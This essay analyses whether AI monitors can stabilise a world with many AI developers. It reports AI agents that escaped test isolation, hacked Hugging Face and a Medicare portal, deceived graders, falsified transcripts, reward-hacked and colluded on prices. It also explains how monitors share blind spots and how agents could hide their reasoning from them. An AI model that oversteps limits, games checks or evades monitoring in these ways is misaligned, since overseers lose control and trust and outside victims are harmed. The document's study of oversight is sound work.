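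An accusation is easiest to verify when the watchdog can point to something definite, such as a malicious line of code. It is much harder to verify a claim that a long research plan would eventually give an AI too much power. Suppose a watchdog gains 1 point when people accept its accusation and loses 3 when they reject it. It then gains on average only if the chance of acceptance is above 75%. It would keep quiet about real misconduct if people would accept the accusation only 60% of the time, and it would report imaginary misconduct if they would accept it 80% of the time. A smaller penalty would lead to more true reports but also more false ones.

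The proposed remedies for collusion are to train the systems to have unrelated goals and to ensure that serious harm would require many of them to cooperate. These are close to Drexler's conditions, so the police force also needs systems that differ from one another.

### Shared blind spots

Systems can also fail together without colluding. If several monitors have learned the same mistake, they will all let the same harmful action through.

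Suppose three monitors check every action, and each misses one harmful action in ten. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same harmful action only 0.1³ of the time, or once in a thousand. Now suppose that 5% of harmful actions are of a kind that none of the monitors can recognise. Each monitor still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining cases. The share that gets past all three is

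0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about one in twenty. That is fifty times as many as before, although each monitor is exactly as accurate as it was. Testing the monitors one at a time would not reveal the difference.

Nearly all of these failures come from the blind spot, so adding a hundred more monitors of the same kind would hardly help, while adding one that caught half of the blind-spot cases would cut the failures roughly in half. But if any monitor can block an action, each new one also adds false alarms.

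A blind spot also weakens deterrence. If a worker could tell which kinds of misconduct no watchdog recognises, it would have no chance of being caught for them, and no penalty would deter it.

### Are today's models different enough?

In the example, the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of about 0.47, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the monitors always err on the same cases. Recent studies of leading models have found similar values.

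Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better answer in 400 pairs. The three models were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A standard formula converts the correlation *ρ* among *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

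*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For these three models, the result is about 1.4.

Using models from different companies doesn't seem to help much. Among six leading models, Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found something similar when fifteen small models estimated quantities. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with less weight on extreme values, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

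*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, about the size of the imaginary blind spot above. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

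Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only about 2.7 independent judges. Across all the questions they were worth about 2.2, while Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth nearly six.

A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), found more of a difference between companies. Across more than 350 models, errors were more alike when models shared a developer or architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed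 at random.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

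The guardrail in the previous section has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, but a monitor that capable may be more likely to share the agent's mistakes.

Mixing strong and weak models is one possible response. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and smaller open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On another set of pairs, designed for safety training, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Some of the independence presumably comes from weak models failing on easy cases, and that kind of independence would not help much against a very capable agent.

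A low average correlation can also be misleading. In an artificial test, Hossain and colleagues changed which answers counted as correct so that a subgroup of judges failed together. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent even as its majority verdicts became less reliable. They recommend checking panels against a small set of trusted examples, but few real examples exist of catastrophic misconduct by advanced AI.

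None of these studies tested monitors watching agents at work, and shared mistakes are not evidence that models would conspire. Developers could still give similar models opposed goals or different information, as Drexler suggests. But changing the instructions may not be enough. Kohli found that rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation, and that asking the models to reason step by step increased it. A monitor built on other principles, such as the Scientist AI, might add more independence than another commercial model, but there is no full version of it to test.

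On present evidence, leading models are not diverse enough to meet Drexler's condition. Using many systems is easier than making them diverse, but it helps little without diversity. For example, the hundreds of agents in the Hugging Face break-in all ran on one company's models.

### What rivals cannot impose on each other

Drexler assumes that the designer can restrict what information each system receives in training and in use. Clymer and colleagues likewise write about systems that one developer deploys. A company can erase its own model's memory, limit its contacts and shut it down if a watchdog catches it misbehaving. It can't do these things to a competitor's model, or easily find out whether the competitor has done them.

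Rivalry already supplies one of the disrupting conditions, because an American company and a Chinese one have opposed interests and each would be glad to expose the other's misconduct. Their monitors could still share blind spots. In Kohli's study, one of the three most similar pairs of models was France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek.

Opposed interests also make accusations harder to believe. Inside a company, managers can decide whether a watchdog has proved its case. If an American watchdog accused a Chinese system, the Chinese government would have reason to suspect a political motive. The watchdog's owners, meanwhile, might be reluctant to penalise it for a false alarm that embarrassed a rival. The system of rewards would need a judge that both sides accepted and that had enough access to check the evidence.

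Another difficulty is the small number of actors, since only a handful of companies have leading models. Two national peacekeeping AIs watching each other would be the smallest possible group.

Drexler wants AI systems to make one-off decisions because repetition helps them collude, but states need repeated dealings to escape a prisoner's dilemma. A possible compromise is for governments to deal with each other repeatedly while their monitors judge each case without any memory of earlier ones, though such monitors might miss a violation spread over many small steps.

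Drexler recognises that his architecture doesn't remove the need for politics. People could still build dangerous agents outside it, so he calls for other systems that would collectively make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve. He argues that this wouldn't require a single AI to dominate the world, but that it may take "a degree of human coordination that is difficult to achieve".

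## How accurate would monitoring have to be, and how has it done so far?

Even monitors that share no blind spots make mistakes, and a small error rate can add up when there are many actions to check. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 agents and monitors all of them. The other inputs are also assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

- Each agent takes 1,000 actions a day that could matter.
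- One action in a million would be catastrophic if it went ahead.
- The monitor flags 0.1% of harmless actions (its false-alarm rate).
- It misses 1% of catastrophic actions (its miss rate).

The number of agents is realistic. OpenAI launched tens of thousands in one set of experiments, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. The rate of catastrophe is a guess, and probably much too high for today's agents.

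The agents together take 30 million actions a day, and 30 of these would be catastrophic. The monitor raises about 30,000 false alarms a day and misses about one catastrophic action every three days. Only one alarm in 1,000 is real. If it takes a person five minutes to check an alarm, the developer needs more than 300 people working eight-hour shifts.

If only one action in a billion were catastrophic, the monitor would miss one about every nine years. But it would still raise 30,000 false alarms a day. The staff would see a real alarm about once a month, after clearing a million false ones, and would find it hard to stay alert.

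### Reviewing the alarms

A second monitor can check the alarms before they reach people. Let *N* be the number of actions, *c* the share that are catastrophic, *f*₁ and *f*₂ the two false-alarm rates, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ the two miss rates. If the two stages make independent errors, then

false alarms ≈ *N* × *f*₁ × *f*₂

missed catastrophes = *N* × *c* × [1 − (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂)]

A second stage can remove most false alarms, because the two stages' false-alarm rates multiply. But a catastrophic action gets through if either stage clears it, so the miss rates roughly add up.

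| Design | False alarms per day | Catastrophic actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor (*f* = 0.1%, *m* = 1%) | 30,000 | One every three days |
| The same monitor, then a reviewer (*f* = 1%, *m* = 2%) | 300 | Almost one a day |
| A more sensitive first stage (*f* = 5%, *m* = 0.1%), then a reviewer (*f* = 0.1%, *m* = 1%) | 1,500 | One every three days |

The reviewer in the last row is no more accurate than the single monitor in the first, but the two-stage system raises only a twentieth as many false alarms. The reviewer has to read 1.5 million actions a day, so it must be an AI. The real reduction in false alarms would probably be smaller, since a harmless action that confuses the first stage may also confuse the second.

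OpenAI now uses such a system. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, lightweight classifiers first look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms from them to catch more real cases. When they flag something, an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent examines whatever the reviewer flags. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers did not flag.

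In the last design in the table, a 5% random sample would nearly double the reviewer's work and, about once every two years, catch a catastrophe the first stage had missed. Random checks are therefore better for learning what a monitor misses than for preventing catastrophes.

### More developers

The number of missed catastrophic actions grows in proportion to the number of developers. If ten developers each ran 30,000 agents with the original monitor, they would miss three such actions a day in total. To miss only one a year worldwide, they would need a miss rate of about one in 110,000.

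Coverage, the share of relevant AI systems that a monitor can observe, may matter even more. If nine of the ten developers used the monitor and one used nothing, the nine would together let through 2.7 catastrophic actions a day and the tenth would let through 30. Improving the monitor would not reduce those 30.

The calculation makes one pessimistic assumption, that every catastrophic action is a single step. A real break-in takes many steps, and each gives the monitor another chance to catch it. Again assuming independent errors, a monitor that missed half of all suspicious steps would miss ten in a row only about 0.1% of the time. An early alarm would then be very likely, and the outcome would depend on how people responded to it.

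### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

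The same report gives the dates on which people could have noticed:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** Another alarm followed the failure of an internal service. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service and shut it down. The tests resumed two days later.
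- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced a security incident. The next day OpenAI contacted it, as a customer, to ask whether any OpenAI data were affected.
- **19–20 July:** A further alarm, about activity inside OpenAI's own systems, led the company to connect its agents with the break-in.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed its part publicly.

iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say that OpenAI noticed the hack only well after Hugging Face, the victim, had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted.

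OpenAI's security tools first raised alarms two weeks before the break-in. On 27 June, the responders knew that agents were using an improvised message board but let the test continue, so a lower miss rate would not have helped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and says that its incident leaders did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

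The break-in also shows that dangerous actions are not spread evenly. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Many agents running into the same obstacle at once could therefore overwhelm a monitor designed for the average rate of dangerous actions. Checks on individual agents may not solve the separate problem of how groups of agents come to behave like this.

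METR's account is the best independent evidence on the case, but it has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says its report identifies every redaction that was important to the conclusions. METR also acknowledges that it made some editorial decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators. METR did not try to confirm OpenAI's own report.

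### Weeks and months of delay

OpenAI took much longer to notice the intrusion in Australia. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an internal agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after searching records of billions of training and evaluation runs. It did not notify Australia until 10 September.

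OpenAI then emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* reports that OpenAI and the agency had their first technical conversation on 22 September.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September. He criticised OpenAI's delay, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

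Agents had also been editing DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, since mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports more than 15,000 edits. Outside researchers published the evidence, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had known for weeks. OpenAI responded that there was no clear standard for reporting such incidents.

In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that models from OpenAI and another developer sometimes went beyond the permitted scope of a hacking test. The test took place on controlled networks built to resemble real ones. OpenAI says that the test began on 25 July and that AISI informed the company on 3 August.

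| Incident | Event | Developer aware | Public disclosure | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 24 September | OpenAI, in a later review |
| DseWiki | From mid-May | Reportedly weeks before disclosure | Early September | Unclear |
| AISI test | From 25 July | 3 August | Later, by OpenAI | AISI |

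OpenAI had documented the Medicare portal intrusion within 55 days of its happening, and told the victim 29 days after that. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, but the second depended on the company's decisions.

Fortune (2026) reports that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the models with the greatest potential for harm to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two days. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki case but would not say when. These deadlines do not guarantee that a victim outside the EU will be told about an incident.

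Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, but investigators have examined it more closely and OpenAI has searched its own records, so this doesn't mean that its agents behave worse than others. The AISI case involved a second developer. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news article from bzh.life, also mentions in passing that a Google Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test in May, but this is weak evidence.

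### Tests with the safeguards off

Several of these cases arose in tests or internal research without the usual safeguards. Developers sometimes switch safeguards off to find out what a model could do without them. In the Hugging Face case, the agents ran without the cyber safeguards, standard instructions or automatic review of actions that OpenAI uses in its products. The Medicare agent was also internal and lacked the typical safeguards of public models.

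The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would break into something. OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. If catastrophic actions became a hundred times rarer in the example at the start of this section, the single monitor would miss one about every eleven months instead of every three days. Prevention can therefore reduce the number of missed actions as much as a hundredfold improvement in the monitor would. Accordingly, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, treats monitoring as one layer of defence alongside alignment, isolated test environments and safeguards that block actions.

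The cases show that a monitor attached only to public products would have missed the year's main incidents. Developers test their most capable models internally before release, often with the fewest restrictions. A monitor meant to stabilise a world with many actors would need access to those tests, which companies and governments are likely to guard most closely.

### What OpenAI changed

The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. It also monitors all internal use of Codex, its coding agent.

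OpenAI has also changed how staff respond to alerts. On 27 June, they let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Now the most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

Such a rule is practical only if there are few false alarms. If each of the 1,500 false alarms a day in the two-stage example triggered a page, responders would receive about one a minute. They might then start dismissing alarms without checking them properly, or the company might raise the threshold for a page.

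When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its current monitors, they raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI had already studied the incident closely, and it says hindsight has made it better at finding this type of behaviour. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that the monitors were not running during the original test and that no one had published an independent validation of the replay.

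A real incident in September is better evidence. A model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days.

One success cannot show how often the monitors fail, because undetected incidents are not counted. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

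Outsiders can help to estimate how much the monitors miss. Diario TI reports that the research group Transluce found three more cases from May and June in which agents probed websites for weaknesses, with no sign that they got in. Transluce reportedly linked two of the cases directly to agents attributed to OpenAI. If two teams searched the same records independently, the overlap between their findings would give a rough estimate of the total. If each team found ten incidents and five were the same, there would be about 20 (10 × 10 / 5), including about five that neither team found. The true number would be higher if both teams tended to miss the same kinds of incident.

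### Can monitors read an agent's reasoning?

Current models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads this reasoning may detect a harmful plan before the agent carries it out. OpenAI aims to monitor the reasoning of every model that can use tools.

According to OpenAI, the July agents were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about their attempts to deceive the automatic graders. One agent that found the message board wrote "OH MY GOD!" in its reasoning. METR could follow enough of the transcripts to explain why agents joined the attack, though it was sometimes unsure what part of a passage meant.

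Records of an agent's actions may be less reliable than its reasoning. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless METR and OpenAI mean different records. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may catch a plan to falsify the record even if the record looks clean.

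This advantage could disappear if developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, because the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. The monitor would then report fewer problems while the behaviour stayed the same. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) includes a section on how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide their reasoning or evade the monitor.

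Training can also make the behaviour worse if nobody notices it in time. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from past training runs and found that some agents had earned rewards for cheating, and that cheating became more common as training went on. In one run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. A monitor that only counted incidents would have missed this because the overall rate stayed roughly constant.

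The classifiers in OpenAI's first layer examine a model's internal activity rather than what it writes, so they might still work if the written reasoning became misleading. But OpenAI is still assessing whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI, which is one reason it sends the random 5% sample to the reviewer.

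## Can every system pass its check while the world still becomes unstable?

The monitors described so far judge systems, or their actions, one at a time. But some harms come from many actions that are each acceptable on their own. For example, a thousand boats can empty a lake of fish even if each takes only a small catch that would do no damage by itself. An inspector who checked each boat separately would approve them all, even without making a mistake.

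The main objection to using a monitoring AI to stabilise a multi-actor world is that every system could pass its check while the world still becomes unstable. Lowering the monitor's miss rate does not answer this objection, because there was no single action for the monitor to catch.

### Racing

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100 points, and each can be careful or hurry. At equal speed, each expects to win 50. If only one hurries, it expects 80 and the other 20. Each developer that hurries also creates a danger, such as a badly tested system or a stolen model, which lowers both developers' scores by 20 points on average. The table gives A's score first.

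| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| A hurries | 60, 0 | 10, 10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer scores 10 more by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and end up with 10 each instead of 50.

A monitor that checks what both developers' systems do and prevents half the damage would raise each developer's payoff to 30 if both hurry. But it would also double the reward for hurrying, from 10 to 20, because hurrying would be safer.

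A monitor could even start a race by making hurrying less harmful. If each developer's hurrying reduced both developers' payoffs by 40, neither would hurry, because hurrying alone would yield 80 − 40 = 40, less than the 50 each gets when neither hurries. If a monitor halved that damage to 20, both would hurry and end up with 10 each instead of 50. More generally, if each developer's hurrying reduces both payoffs by *h*, a developer does better by hurrying whenever *h* is below 30, and when both hurry each gets 50 − 2*h*. The monitor would have to prevent almost all the damage to bring them back near 50. Checking outputs is unlikely to do that, because some of the damage, such as theft from a poorly guarded data centre, doesn't involve an AI's outputs.

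The numbers are invented and are based on the assumption that the developers bear much of the harm themselves. If most of it fell on other people, the developers would be even more tempted to hurry.

A monitor that showed each developer how fast the other was going would change their incentives if the game repeats. It might report the size of training runs or how long each developer spent on safety tests. Suppose another round follows with probability *d*, and each developer stays careful until it sees the other hurry, after which it hurries for good. In the first version of the game, a developer that hurries first gains 10 once and loses 40 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is *d*/(1 − *d*), so staying careful has the higher expected payoff if *d* is above 0.2.

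The monitor need not be very good. If it reveals hurrying with probability *q* in each round, restraint pays when

*q* > (1 − *d*) / (4*d*)

The monitor has to catch hurrying 25% of the time if *d* = 0.5, but only about 3% of the time if *d* = 0.9. If *d* is below 0.2, even a perfect monitor fails. *d* could be that low near the end of a race to superintelligence, if both sides believe that whoever wins the next round wins for good.

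False alarms are also a problem. If the monitor wrongly reports hurrying in 1% of rounds, two developers who never forgive will keep their truce for about 100 rounds on average. A more forgiving rule would make the truce last longer but deter hurrying less. Leaving the response to AI agents might also be unwise, since *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites research in which language-model agents cooperated in repeated games but rarely forgave.

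### Harm without a culprit

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), describes a disaster in which nobody does anything as clearly wrong as knowingly rushing in a race. In his scenario, companies automate their management because those that do so outcompete the rest. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until people can no longer follow what they are doing or why. Eventually this "production web" uses up resources that people need to survive.

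No AI in the story rebels against its owner. If one company dropped out, a competitor would take over its business, so a monitor that blocked one company would hardly change the outcome.

Critch's account is a story that skips over the many points at which governments might step in. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give more modest examples with more evidence. They distinguish three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict occurs between agents with different goals, and collusion is cooperation that harms someone else.

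In one experiment, two language models controlled simulated cars that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. The researchers trained one model on American rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. Each car would have passed a test of its own country's rules, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

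In the GovSim benchmark, groups of AI agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. Researchers tested 15 language models, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

Hammond and colleagues describe how an attacker can split a cyberattack into harmless-looking steps and give them to different models, each of which passes its own safety evaluation. If the models belong to different companies, no company's monitor sees the whole attack.

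*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes security in multi-agent systems as non-compositional, meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. It adds that harmful coordination may look just like ordinary interaction, even to an observer who can read every message.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

The best-studied example is pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two AI agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent used GPT-4, was given both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents could not message each other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest colluding.

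Under the researchers' demand formula, a product that costs 1 to supply has a competitive price of about 1.47, at which each seller earns about 22 per period. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn about 34 on each. But if one seller stays at 1.92, the other can earn about 41 for a period by cutting its price to 1.66. The sellers therefore face the same kind of choice as the two developers, except that the public is better off if the sellers fail to cooperate.

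Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. One repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both. With the first prompt, they were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to a monopolist's.

The agents' written concern about price wars seems to be part of the reason. The researchers reset the simulation to an earlier point, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Its price rose on average by about 5% of the monopolist's markup. They also erased some of the agent's other notes, so the sentence may not explain the whole effect. But when they used the same procedure to insert plans to undercut the other seller, prices fell by a similar amount. The agents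 also tended to answer a price cut with a smaller cut of their own, which is how sellers in a cartel discourage cheating.

A monitor reading the agents' plans would have found little to object to. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and wanting to avoid one is normal for a business. A merchant who asked ChatGPT whether it would collude would have been told firmly that it would not. Fish and colleagues point out that customers could pay too much even if every merchant acted in good faith.

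Honest reporting of the agents' reasoning is not enough either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models in markets with two or three sellers. The most collusive model accurately reported its intention to cooperate, but its explanation of how it reached its prices was unreliable. The model that explained its pricing most reliably still kept prices above the competitive level.

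It is less clear how well the effect survives when the sellers differ. Fish and colleagues still found it when they gave the firms different pricing agents and when they repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-5.2. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of identical, patient agents kept prices high but that differences between agents weakened the collusion. Real markets are more complicated than these simulations, but there is some evidence from them too. According to Hammond and colleagues, profit margins at German petrol stations with a single competitor rose by 28% after stations adopted pricing algorithms, which were much simpler than language models.

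High prices are much less serious than war or catastrophe, but the experiments matter for stability because they show AI systems reaching a harmful joint outcome without an agreement, a secret message or a forbidden action.

The race game and the pricing experiment also complicate the case for openness. Seeing each other's moves helps the two developers in the race game hold back, which benefits the public, but seeing each other's prices helps the two sellers in the pricing experiment avoid undercutting each other, so the public pays more. A monitor may therefore need to report some things to a regulator and keep them from competitors.

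### Losing influence slowly

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the objection from markets to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems can do most of this work, these institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less power to make them respond.

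Each decision to hand work to AI may be reasonable. A company replaces its accountants with a cheaper and more accurate system, and a ministry lets an AI assess benefit claims because it makes fewer mistakes. Both decisions would pass a guardrail's check, and perhaps should. But suppose that each year AI takes over 5% of the decisions people still make. After 20 years, people would make about 36% of the decisions they make today, and after 50 years about 8%.

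The changes can also reinforce one another. A government that depends on a few AI companies for most of its revenue has reason to write laws that suit them, and those laws may speed up the replacement of workers. Voters would keep their formal rights, but strikes and tax revolts would lose much of their force. If the process went far enough, people might be unable to reverse it. That would violate the third condition for stability, that no one takes permanent control, even though no one had set out to.

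People with obedient and truthful AI advisers would probably see this coming and could ask for help to prevent it. But a company that kept its human accountants would still have higher costs than its rivals, so the advisers would have to help people agree on limits, such as taxes or laws that reserve certain decisions for humans.

This argument is harder to test than the one about prices, because the process could take decades and would look like ordinary economic growth for much of that time. Past automation removed many jobs without leaving people powerless, but people still had plenty of other work that machines could not do.

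### Safe systems and dangerous owners

Bengio accepts that his guardrail does not solve these problems. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), from the careers advice organisation and podcast producer 80,000 Hours, reports an interview in which he said that "technical safety is not sufficient". In the organisation's summary, Bengio thinks technical safety alone won't solve misuse, extreme concentration of power or dangerous races.

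Bengio now thinks a global dictatorship built with AI is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent such a loss. He wants a coalition of countries to share control of advanced AI and to promise not to use it to dominate others.

In a comment on the interview, Michael Dickens gives an example of how little an honest answer might change. Suppose a Scientist AI says that a plan for building superintelligence has an 88.5% chance of ending in disaster. A few careful people abandon the plan. Many others never ask about the risk and get the AI to help them build superintelligence. A third group knows the risk but goes ahead, because it would rather be first than leave the job to people who never asked.

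Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that work on safe AI can make matters worse. His main example is training from human feedback, which researchers developed to make models behave as people wanted. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become a very successful product, and that success helped to set off the current AI race. The same techniques that make one model follow a company's rules can also make another follow a military's or a terrorist's.

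Safeguards may also be cheap to remove. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model much more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nielsen sees the basic danger as the power that superintelligence would give to anyone, whether or not the AI stays under control.

Nielsen's argument applies to some monitors more than others. A guardrail that a company sells with its agents makes them more attractive to buy, as training from human feedback did for AI models. An inspection system run by outsiders helps sales much less. Nielsen suggests asking whether a piece of work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, and outside inspection does better on that test. He admits that he doesn't see a complete path to success for the alternatives he prefers.

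The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that disaster could follow even if every superintelligence obeyed its owner. Any owner could order an AI to hide, improve itself and build weapons, and the first to attack would probably win. The post compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. The most ruthless owner would have an advantage, because more decent people would hesitate to risk mass destruction.

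The risk of an attack grows with the number of owners. If each had an independent 1% chance of ordering an attack in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 9% with nine owners and 63% with 100. The post acknowledges that nuclear deterrence has worked so far among nine countries, and suggests that a handful of governments with superintelligences might also survive for a while.

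The conclusion depends heavily on the claim that the first to attack wins. One commenter objects that if this were true, the first responsible owner could use that advantage to stop anyone else from building a rival. The author replies that doing so could still be bloody, so responsible owners might put it off until someone worse had acted.

A monitor that checked only for obedience would approve the attack, since the AI would be doing what its owner asked. A guardrail that checked for harm would block it, unless the owner had already removed the guardrail. Protection against a reckless owner therefore requires a monitor that the owner cannot switch off and that covers every owner, including any who are hiding.

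### Watching groups and totals

Monitors could, however, look at groups of systems rather than one at a time. For instance, the agents that broke into Hugging Face used a shared message board, and a monitor could treat the appearance of such a board as a warning in itself.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* mentions researchers who audit pricing agents by their regret, the extra profit a seller could have made with different prices. In the pricing experiment, a seller that stayed at the monopoly price would pass up about 7 points of profit per period. An auditor would have reason to investigate if this continued month after month. Regret does not prove collusion, since a badly designed program also misses profits, but an auditor can measure it without finding a secret message or an incriminating plan. This partly answers Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, because an auditor may be able to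 see the harm even when the coordination is hidden.

An auditor that finds collusion still has to act on it. *Institutional AI* (2026) sets out to compare principles written into the agents' prompts with rules that an outside system enforces. It builds on an earlier experiment with two sellers that had different costs. In all ten reported runs, the sellers divided up the market, each specialising in the product it could make more cheaply.

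Limits on the combined activity of AI systems can work even if nobody can identify which system is at fault. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to Hammond and colleagues, high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it, and a temporary halt to trading was part of the response. They suggest similar pauses for AI systems whose joint behaviour crosses a threshold. Regulators could also cap the number of agents that interact, or prevent too many from updating at the same time.

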